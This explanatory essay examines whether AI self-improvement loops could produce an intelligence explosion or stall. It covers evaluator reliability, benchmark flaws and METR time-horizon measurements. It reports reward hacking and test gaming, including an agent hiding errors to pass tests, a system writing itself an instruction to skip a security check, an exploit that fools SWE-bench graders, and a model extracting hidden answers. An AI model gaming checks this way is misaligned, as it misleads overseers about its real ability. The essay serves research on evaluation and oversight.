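| Measure | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
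| Staff's own estimate of how much Claude speeds up their work | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, against under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run coding models internally | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

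The fifth figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Tadepalli describes a catalogue in which Anthropic divides its research into 378 kinds of task and rates how far AI has automated each. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

None of these figures measures progress. Lines of code measure activity, and OpenAI's figure measures how much computing it uses for AI labour, not what that labour achieves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, so a company can evidently merge eight times as much code per engineer without its research going eight times as fast.

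Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the present feedback loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

- The returns to research. They use a value of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI capability to better software, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
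- The extra research effort that each additional point on that index provides.

The product has to exceed 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimate that they became four times as productive over that period. If so, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

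The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up engineers doesn't speed up the experiments they run. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But the other two quantities are also uncertain, and an r of 1.89 instead of 1 would lower the threshold to about 8%, just below the estimate of 9%.

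Two METR employees helped write the paper. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, before the paper's September version, they call its calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because the loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, a period when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at the present rate.

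Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. If r were below 1, each such system could build a better successor, but each successor would take longer to build than the last.

### Four requirements

An explosion driven by software alone has four main requirements:

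1. **Returns.** Each doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency, and this has to remain true for many doublings.
2. **Computing.** AI researchers have to be able to make up for a limited supply of computing. Alternatively, AI could earn enough money to pay for more computers, but building them would take time.
3. **Automation.** AI has to take over all the research tasks, or at least keep reducing the share left to people quickly enough that they don't hold up the rest.
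4. **A trustworthy signal.** The loop has to keep changes that make AI better and reject those that only seem to. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a system's answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and gets worse where they can't.

Wireheading has no direct effect on the first two. A system that stopped pursuing research would no longer contribute to the third, and people or other systems would have to take over its work. The fourth can fail even when every system is working at full capacity, because a loop that rewards the wrong changes will keep making them.

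## Reward hacking inside the self-improvement loop

Suppose the company lets its bug-repairing agent rewrite its own code. Every night the agent proposes a rewrite, and a test suite measures how many of 200 sample bugs the new version repairs. The company keeps the rewrite if the number goes up. One night the agent proposes a rewrite that hides error messages instead of fixing their causes. More tests pass, so the company keeps it. The next night, the agent starts from this version, and a rewrite that hides errors more thoroughly would score even higher.

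This is the weak limit on an intelligence explosion. The agent is still working, and it may have found the change by chance, as Eurisko found the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. But because the loop keeps any change the evaluator accepts, the company could believe it was watching an intelligence explosion while its agent got worse.

### How many false improvements a loop can absorb

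Suppose a true improvement raises the agent's ability by 3% and a false one lowers it by 1.5%. The evaluator can't distinguish them, so each raises the measured score by 3%. The table shows the result of 100 accepted changes for an agent whose ability and score both start at 1.

| Share of accepted changes that are true | Measured score | Real ability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 19 |
| 90% | 19 | 12 |
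| 50% | 19 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 19 | 0.84 |

If a share p of the changes are true, each accepted change multiplies real ability by 1.03^p × 0.985^(1 − p) on average. This equals 1, and growth stops, when about a third of the changes are true, so a loop can make many small mistakes and still progress. When half the changes are false, ability grows about a quarter as fast per accepted change as it would with a perfect evaluator. That would delay an explosion but not prevent one that the returns to research and the supply of computing would otherwise allow.

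The share of accepted changes that are true improvements depends on the proposals as well as the evaluator. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are true improvements, and the evaluator accepts 90 of those. If it also accepts 1% of the 900 bad proposals, nine get through and 91% of accepted changes are true improvements. If it accepts 10%, 90 get through and the share falls to half. If it accepts 20%, the share falls to a third and growth stops.

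This rate of wrong acceptances creates a ceiling only if it rises as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose it starts at 1% and rises in proportion to ability. It then reaches 20% when the agent is 20 times as capable as at the start. Above 20%, accepted changes do more harm than good, so ability falls back and hovers around 20 times its starting level. If the rate rises only with the square root of ability, growth continues until the agent is about 400 times as capable. If developers improve the evaluator quickly enough to hold the rate at 10%, there is no ceiling. The ceiling therefore requires hacking to improve faster than the evaluator's checks, much as the strong limit required hacking the reward to get easier faster than self-improvement does.

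A more capable agent might also make better proposals. If half of them were real improvements, the company could accept every proposal untested and the agent would still improve. So a poor evaluator matters most when good proposals are rare, or when the agent has become skilled at producing changes that only look good.

### Why no automatic evaluator can be perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program can evaluate every possible change without making a mistake, so developers can't avoid the problem by building an evaluator that is always right.

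The proof treats an agent as a computer program. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The evaluator V examines the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always finish by accepting or rejecting q. A perfect V would accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

Suppose someone claims to have built a perfect V. Choose a p that scores 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

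1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so V has rejected a true improvement. The first step requires q to have access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

Several obvious workarounds also fail. An evaluator that only has to find one improvement in a list that contains at least one can be trapped in a similar way. An evaluator that decides partly at random will still have at least a one-in-three chance of error on some proposal. Keeping the evaluator's code secret would make q much harder to write, but q would still exist.

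The theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee. It is consistent with an evaluator that is wrong once in a billion proposals. Either half of the guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since an evaluator that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a more useful example. It accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, so it misses infinitely many real ones but could still find plenty. Moser and colleagues agree that self-improvement remains possible, and they note that the theorem doesn't cover evaluators that consult a person. The theorem does apply to every automatic test that developers have used so far, but AI has improved anyway, so it is a weak argument for a limit on self-improvement.

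### Passing every test and getting worse

An automatic evaluator can always be right if its task is narrower. Suppose it considers a limited number of proposed programs and scores each one on its output after a fixed number of steps. It can then run them all and pick one that scores higher, if there is one. The program q no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the evaluator to get the verdict. The evaluator takes longer than the time limit, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

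A program's score under a time limit can differ from its real ability. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. In a version with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to solve another at all.

| Accepted updates | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Solved at all (true score) |
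|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The evaluator has applied its own standard correctly, and no deception is involved. This result is more worrying than the theorem because it doesn't need a program as contrived as q. Developers do set time limits, and a change that replaces slow, careful work with quick answers could easily pass.

The proof shows only that such a series exists. A real loop would also find updates that speed up one task without affecting the others, and the proof gives no reason to think that harmful updates would be more common. The damage is also easy to detect by rerunning the tests with a longer time limit, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing that occasionally. It is still unknown how far quality could drift if the agent learned when to expect the longer tests.

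### From proof checkers to self-assessment

How often evaluators go wrong in practice depends a great deal on what kind they are. The survey of self-improvement research by Chen and colleagues ranks them from most to least reliable:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | It works for few tasks |
| Running the result | A test suite or benchmark | A wrong answer can pass |
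| Learned judge | A language model that grades essays | It is limited by its own competence, and systems can learn to please it |
| The model's own signals | How confident the model is, or how often its answers agree | They are the easiest to game |

Systems appear to improve most when the evaluator checks their work against something outside the model. AlphaEvolve, Google's program for discovering algorithms, keeps a change only if the changed program scores better when it runs. It found faster matrix-multiplication routines and better ways to schedule work in data centres, which Google uses in its own AI infrastructure. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount of change per revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and the models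 mostly reworded their earlier answers. When they received a single outside check at the third round, they made larger changes again.

Chen and colleagues call the link between evaluator and improvement qualitative, "not a measured law". Mathematics and programming have reliable evaluators, but they also have plenty of training data and problems of graded difficulty, which might explain some of the progress.

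A reliable evaluator isn't always enough, either. The survey cites work by Jianzhe Lin on training models to write code, in which the reward was whether the code really passed. The share of problems a model solved on its first attempt rose, then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The collapse came from unstable training rather than reward hacking.

AI research needs evaluators from more than one row of the table. Developers can run a new training method and see whether it reaches the same benchmark score with less compute. It is much harder to check a judgment about which ideas deserve an expensive trial. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions and were consistently too optimistic. In the example with 1,000 proposals, such a judge would have a high rate of wrong acceptances.

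### Confident mistakes

Methods in the bottom row of the ranking are tempting because they need no answer key. A common one is to have a model answer the same question several times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can go wrong. The model supplies the standard by which the training program judges it. Unlike Africa and Ting's models, though, it doesn't write its own grade, so it can't just put down a high number.

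Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and a model gives it in two attempts out of ten and says 12 in the other eight. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to both right ones, so all ten rewards are wrong. If the model had been less sure, with five answers of 12, two of 15 and three other wrong answers, seven of the ten rewards would have been wrong. More of the rewards are wrong when the model is more confident in its mistake, and training on them makes it even more confident. When the majority is right, the same process strengthens the right answer.

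A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to the share of attempts that agree with it. In the first case, 12 would earn 0.8 and 15 would earn 0.2. The average error in the reward falls from 1 to 0.8, but training still pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems and added controlled errors to the rewards to find out which kinds do the most damage. As they added more errors, the model learned more slowly and its best performance fell, until training collapsed. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model towards wrong answers instead of only weakening the push towards right ones.

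This is direct evidence that a bad evaluator puts a ceiling on ability, and that developers can raise the ceiling. Tan and colleagues trained several models together, pooled their answers to set the rewards, and used disagreements between them to find confident mistakes. The resulting model did 6.2% better than the best earlier self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. Pooling helps as long as the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from similar data, they may share some mistakes, which a vote among them won't reveal.

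### Self-play and model collapse

In self-play, a model also writes the problems it trains on. This can work well when a program checks the solutions, as in theorem proving. When the model judges its own solutions, its judgements can become more lenient without the solutions getting better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a self-play study in which the model accepted more and more of its own answers while its accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally measured correctness fell.

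The first case resembles the example in which a third of accepted changes are true improvements, and the second resembles the one in which even fewer are. Anyone looking only at the judge's scores would have seen steady progress in both.

The training problems can get worse too. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, models that write problems for other models tend to settle on a narrow range that earns reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. One study they cite found that self-play keeps working only if developers control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something outside the model. Without both, it usually collapses.

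A related problem, model collapse, can occur without any judge when models train repeatedly on their own output. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences for its successor to learn from, and each has a 1% chance of being of some unusual kind. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is of that kind. The successor may then never produce such a sentence, in which case neither will any model that learns from it. As rare sentences disappear, each generation retains less information about unusual cases. The computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2024.

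Researchers dispute whether model collapse limits self-improvement. Hector Zenil argues that a system must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. Others have sustained training on a system's own output by filtering the data or mixing in real examples. These findings are compatible, because a system can still get outside information by running its programs on real computers and doing experiments, which can give surprising results. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has established how little outside information is enough. Until someone does, model collapse is a good reason to doubt that an AI could improve indefinitely by training only on its own output, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could improve by doing research.

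### How flawed expert-built tests can be

Test suites are in the second row of the ranking, and AI companies rely on them heavily. SWE-bench, which asks AI systems to repair real bugs in public software, shows how hard it is to write good tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts its history. When 93 software developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, researchers found that the tests for 26 of those 500 tasks still let wrong repairs pass.

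In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, because flawed tests are one reason models fail, but these 82 alone are 16% of the full set. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Outside audits also led to repairs of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, and Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use the command line.

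Tests that accept wrong repairs harm a self-improvement loop more than tests that reject correct ones, because the loop keeps bad ideas rather than just losing good ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official evaluator ran its tests inside an environment that the submitted repair could alter, then accepted their output without checking it.

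The exploit also shows why a low error rate on ordinary attempts may mean little. A test suite might correctly judge 99% of the repairs programmers would normally write and still accept every repair that uses the exploit. A loop that tries thousands of changes and keeps the highest scorers efficiently finds such errors.

### Having AI write the tests

If people can't write enough good tests, AI might write them. The Veritas system, built mainly at ByteDance, has a language model write an evaluator from a task's description, without seeing a solution. Its instructions deal with some typical mistakes. For example, an agent might say it cancelled a booking when it hadn't. If the database and the agent's messages disagree, the evaluator has to go by the database.

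Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of these evaluators with official ones they had checked first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Veritas scored between 0.47 and 0.79 across four benchmarks. Seven other coding tools used the same language model, and the best on each benchmark scored between 0.39 and 0.73. The evaluators that worked erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is less harmful in a self-improvement loop than accepting wrong ones.

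Veritas also improved itself a little. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one change to it, and the researchers kept the change only if agreement with the official verdicts rose on a separate set of tasks. They kept four of the 32 changes. This self-improvement loop produces a better evaluator, so AI progress can improve checking too.

But the loop needed official verdicts to learn from, and those came from tests that people had built and Zhang and colleagues had checked. Also, none of the attempts it judged came from a system searching for ways to fool the evaluator. For SWE-bench Verified, they were a correct repair, an empty one, and a correct one with a line missing. We therefore can't tell from these results how well Veritas would work inside a loop that did try to fool it.

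### A loop that found its own score misleading

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) report a loop that ran into a misleading score and recovered. They built a system that trains a language model without human help between the initial set-up and the final submission. It competed in a public contest to improve a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model at logic puzzles.

In each round of the system, eight copies of a coding agent tried training recipes, with one repeating the standard recipe to show how much results varied by chance. Another agent collected the results, and a third planned the next round. Every recipe had two scores, one from the system's internal test and one from the contest's public leaderboard.

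At first the agents looked for the puzzles with the lowest internal scores and trained the model on more of them. They raised the score on equation puzzles, which had long been stuck around 0.65, to as high as 0.82. The overall internal score reached a record of 0.93 to 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The planning agent then requested recipes that raised the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one, such as training less on over-represented kinds of puzzle. After four rounds the model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

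The system worked out that its own measure had become misleading and responded sensibly, which is more than Eurisko managed. Shi and colleagues present this as the system's discovery, but people had written rules telling the planning agent to treat the leaderboard, an outside measure, as authoritative and to watch for gaps between the two scores. The agent could read these rules but couldn't change them. In an intelligence explosion, someone would have to supply a similar outside measure for abilities that no contest tests.

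There is also a risk of repeating the mistake with the leaderboard, because it stopped being an independent check once the agents used its scores to choose recipes. A gain from 0.85 to 0.86 could partly reflect luck or a better fit to that particular set of puzzles. The risk may be modest, since Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies that found less of this overfitting on Kaggle, the site that hosted the contest, than worst-case theory predicts.

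### Whether hacking outpaces checking

The case for a ceiling starts with the rising cost of checking. Small experiments in training AI take minutes, so researchers can repeat them until chance differences average out. Shi and colleagues' training runs took far longer to repeat. They estimate very roughly that a trial at this scale costs 1,000 times as much as one with the small models that most automated research has used. If developers respond with fewer or shorter tests, they will wrongly accept changes more often.

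Some false improvements are also hard to remove. Pu and colleagues experimented with Hyperagents, a system that can revise how it improves itself. They planted tasks in its benchmark that were easier to complete by skipping a security check on web connections. The system wrote itself a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A clean benchmark for general ability may never penalise such a flaw, so the flaw can last for many generations.

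Maier, Maier and David (2025) add a more general argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A system trained on an imperfect measure may get better for a while and then get worse as training continues. They argue that nobody can predict the turning point, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit how hard they optimise.

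Developers may not need to predict the turning point if they can recognise it when they reach it. The planning agent in A-Evolve-Training did so by comparing two scores. This works only if the second score is sound and the harm is reversible. Maier and colleagues worry about a system that already resists correction by the time anyone notices, and a later test would not help with that. But such a system would already be very capable, so their argument supports a warning about safety better than it supports a prediction that progress will stop early.

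Some errors that let false improvements through, however, are ordinary statistical mistakes with known remedies. If a loop tries 100 worthless changes and keeps the one with the best score, it will probably keep a lucky one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's REUSE framework accounts for this. In their experiments, the share of false promotions was as high as 20.7% with existing methods and zero with REUSE. Even the higher figure is far below the two thirds that would stop growth in the earlier example, though in practice a false improvement could do more damage than the 1.5% assumed there.

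Developers also have strong reasons to pay for good checks. If a company sells a coding agent that hides errors, its customers will complain, even if the agent scores well on tests. That feedback is slow, but not every check in the loop has to be fast. Developers can run quick tests each night and a thorough audit each month, and go back to an earlier version if the audit goes badly. False improvements then waste at most a month's work, provided the audit can find them.

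Published experiments can't yet show which side is winning. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks that hadn't been used to choose the changes, and only 22% ran the whole loop more than once and checked the results. Twenty-six claimed that the system had got better at improving itself, but only four compared an earlier and a later version of the improvement method from the same starting point with the same budget.

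A useful experiment would hold the evaluator fixed, let systems of increasing ability propose changes to the same starting program, and have experts inspect the changes the evaluator accepts. The share of accepted changes that the experts find aren't real improvements, measured at each level of ability, would show how quickly hacking gets easier. Repeating the experiment with evaluators that the same systems helped build would show whether checking keeps up with hacking.

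## Whether human level is a likely stopping point

If reward hacking improves faster than the checks against it, a self-improvement loop stalls at some level of ability. That level depends on the safeguards and tests that developers build, so it need not be close to human level. The limit would fall near human ability only if something about people caused it to.

### Learning from people and being judged by them

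A language model first learns to predict text, nearly all of which people wrote. If it predicted this text perfectly, it would answer a medical question as a person would, including any mistakes. One might therefore expect progress to slow as a model approaches human level.

Even imitation can do a little better than that. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A system that gives whatever diagnosis at least two of them would give is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). It could also know more than any one person by learning from chemists and lawyers as well. But it would keep any mistake that all the doctors share, and it could not discover things nobody knows through imitation alone.

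Trial and error can get past this limit if something other than a person keeps score. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. The rules of each game determined who had won.

The limit is harder to escape when people have to rate the system's answers. Suppose that on easy questions they give 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, but on questions beyond their own knowledge they give 0.9 to a wrong answer that sounds convincing and 0.6 to a right one that sounds strange. Training will make the system correct on the easy questions and convincing on the hard ones, even if it doesn't know that it is fooling anyone. Its ratings keep rising, but its ability on hard questions stops growing at about the point where the raters can no longer tell which answers are right. This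 is the weak limit again, and here there is a reason for it to appear near human level.

The limit depends, though, on what people can check, and they can often check work much harder than any they could do themselves. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, but anyone with a computer can multiply the factors together to check the answer. An engineer can time a faster chip that they couldn't have designed. On tasks like these, people could supervise a system well past their own level. On others, such as choosing which line of research will matter in ten years, experts disagree even about human proposals, so the limit might fall below human level.

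Proof checkers and experiments extend the range further. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, verifies every step, however long or ingenious the proof. Unless the checker has a bug, a cleverer prover can't get a bad step past it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

The ability of the people who protect a reward is a poor guide to the ability a system needs to reach it. A system about as clever as those people should have some chance of getting past their protections, so the strong limit might also fall near human level. But Eurisko spoiled its own standards with far less than human ability, and a good cipher can withstand people much cleverer than its inventor.

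Human ability is not a natural limit for AI, except where AI systems depend on people to teach them, judge their work or secure their reward signals. The human brain had to run on about 20 watts and fit in a head that could pass through the birth canal. A data centre has neither constraint. Machines will have their own limits, but it would be a coincidence if those matched ours.

### Where AI systems match or beat people

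In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, and that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A correct new proof goes beyond what everyone who has worked on the problem had achieved. We can learn little from the number of manuscripts, since a new theorem can be trivial.

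When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so people as a group could already solve them all, but very few individuals could work at this level in so many branches of mathematics.

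ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. How a model compares with people depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation treats the 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, and by that score Astra is still below human level.

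AI systems have also beaten experts at persuasion. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This superhuman result makes a limit at human level more plausible, because a system that can out-argue experts could mislead a human judge.

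Some of these records may already be out of date. In *AI #197*, from early December, the blogger thezvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. He thought it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, an example of ability rising unevenly.

### Research without an answer key

Most of these tests can be scored by checking an answer or a count. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that can't be scored this way. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed in character. Each agent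 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. The one working on changed data gave up six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. The paper's reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent finished with 59% of its model-use budget unspent.

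This agent stopped trying with most of its budget left, a bit like the idle machine of the ceiling argument, but it hadn't got what it was working for. The reviewing program that Kirgis and colleagues gave it never recommended acceptance, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs, though some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result came close. So a system can fall short of human level without having found an easier source of reward. These two systems fell short because they were bad at judging what good research requires.

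The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. If models can recognise good research before they can produce it, developers could use the models' verdicts to train them to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several of the study's lead researchers acknowledge that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways, but had no access to Anthropic's strongest models. One of the lead researchers, Arvind Narayanan, wrote that he was "very open" to these limits shifting quickly, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and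 Measurement* (2026).

Later results show a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

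AI agents are still below human level at research, but they are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The latest rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

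Whether a system has reached human level can also depend on the budget. METR compared AI agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work should buy about 4%. The best agents were better value than people only up to a budget of roughly $3,300 at most. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

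### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure puts models and people on one scale. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers record how long skilled people take to do a range of software and reasoning tasks, then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

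One simple curve of this kind is p = 1/(1 + t/h), where p is the success rate, t is how long the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon. If h is eight hours, the model succeeds on a third of 16-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Real models show a similar gap. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at four hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, and it is for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

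Measurements also get unreliable near the top of the scale. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite were meant to take 16 hours or more. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

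### How cheating blurs the measurement

Reward hacking makes this much worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated unusually often. In some attempts the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

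| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same set of attempts can give different time horizons depending on how we count cheating. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if we ignore the attempts where it cheated and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first two figures suggest a horizon below 20 hours, and the third suggests one above it.

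None of the three rules measures how often the model would have succeeded if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure means assuming the model would have failed all of those attempts anyway, and counting it as success gives the model credit for a different skill. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

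This is a serious problem for a self-improvement loop, because an evaluator that missed the cheating would report a time horizon at least 24 times as long as the one METR's usual rule gives.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. But agents succeed only about half the time on OpenAI's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

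Part of the gap comes from how METR timed its tasks. Naam notes that METR used generally skilled programmers, and that someone who already knows the particular field could be up to ten times faster. His figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the whole gap. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were all ones a program could score. Real work often can't be scored that way, so the week-long horizon is best read as a measure of ability at well-specified work.

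### What continued growth rules out

AI systems kept getting more capable in 2026 while frequently hacking their tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This continued progress counts against any version of the ceiling argument in which systems stall as soon as they can game their evaluators.

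GPT-5.6 Sol may support the idea of a ceiling. With cheating counted as failure, its time horizon was roughly the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, so it may have learned to cheat instead of learning to do the work. METR's data can't rule this out for one model. It is less plausible for the whole field, given the later results in mathematics, where a Lean proof leaves much less room for cheating.

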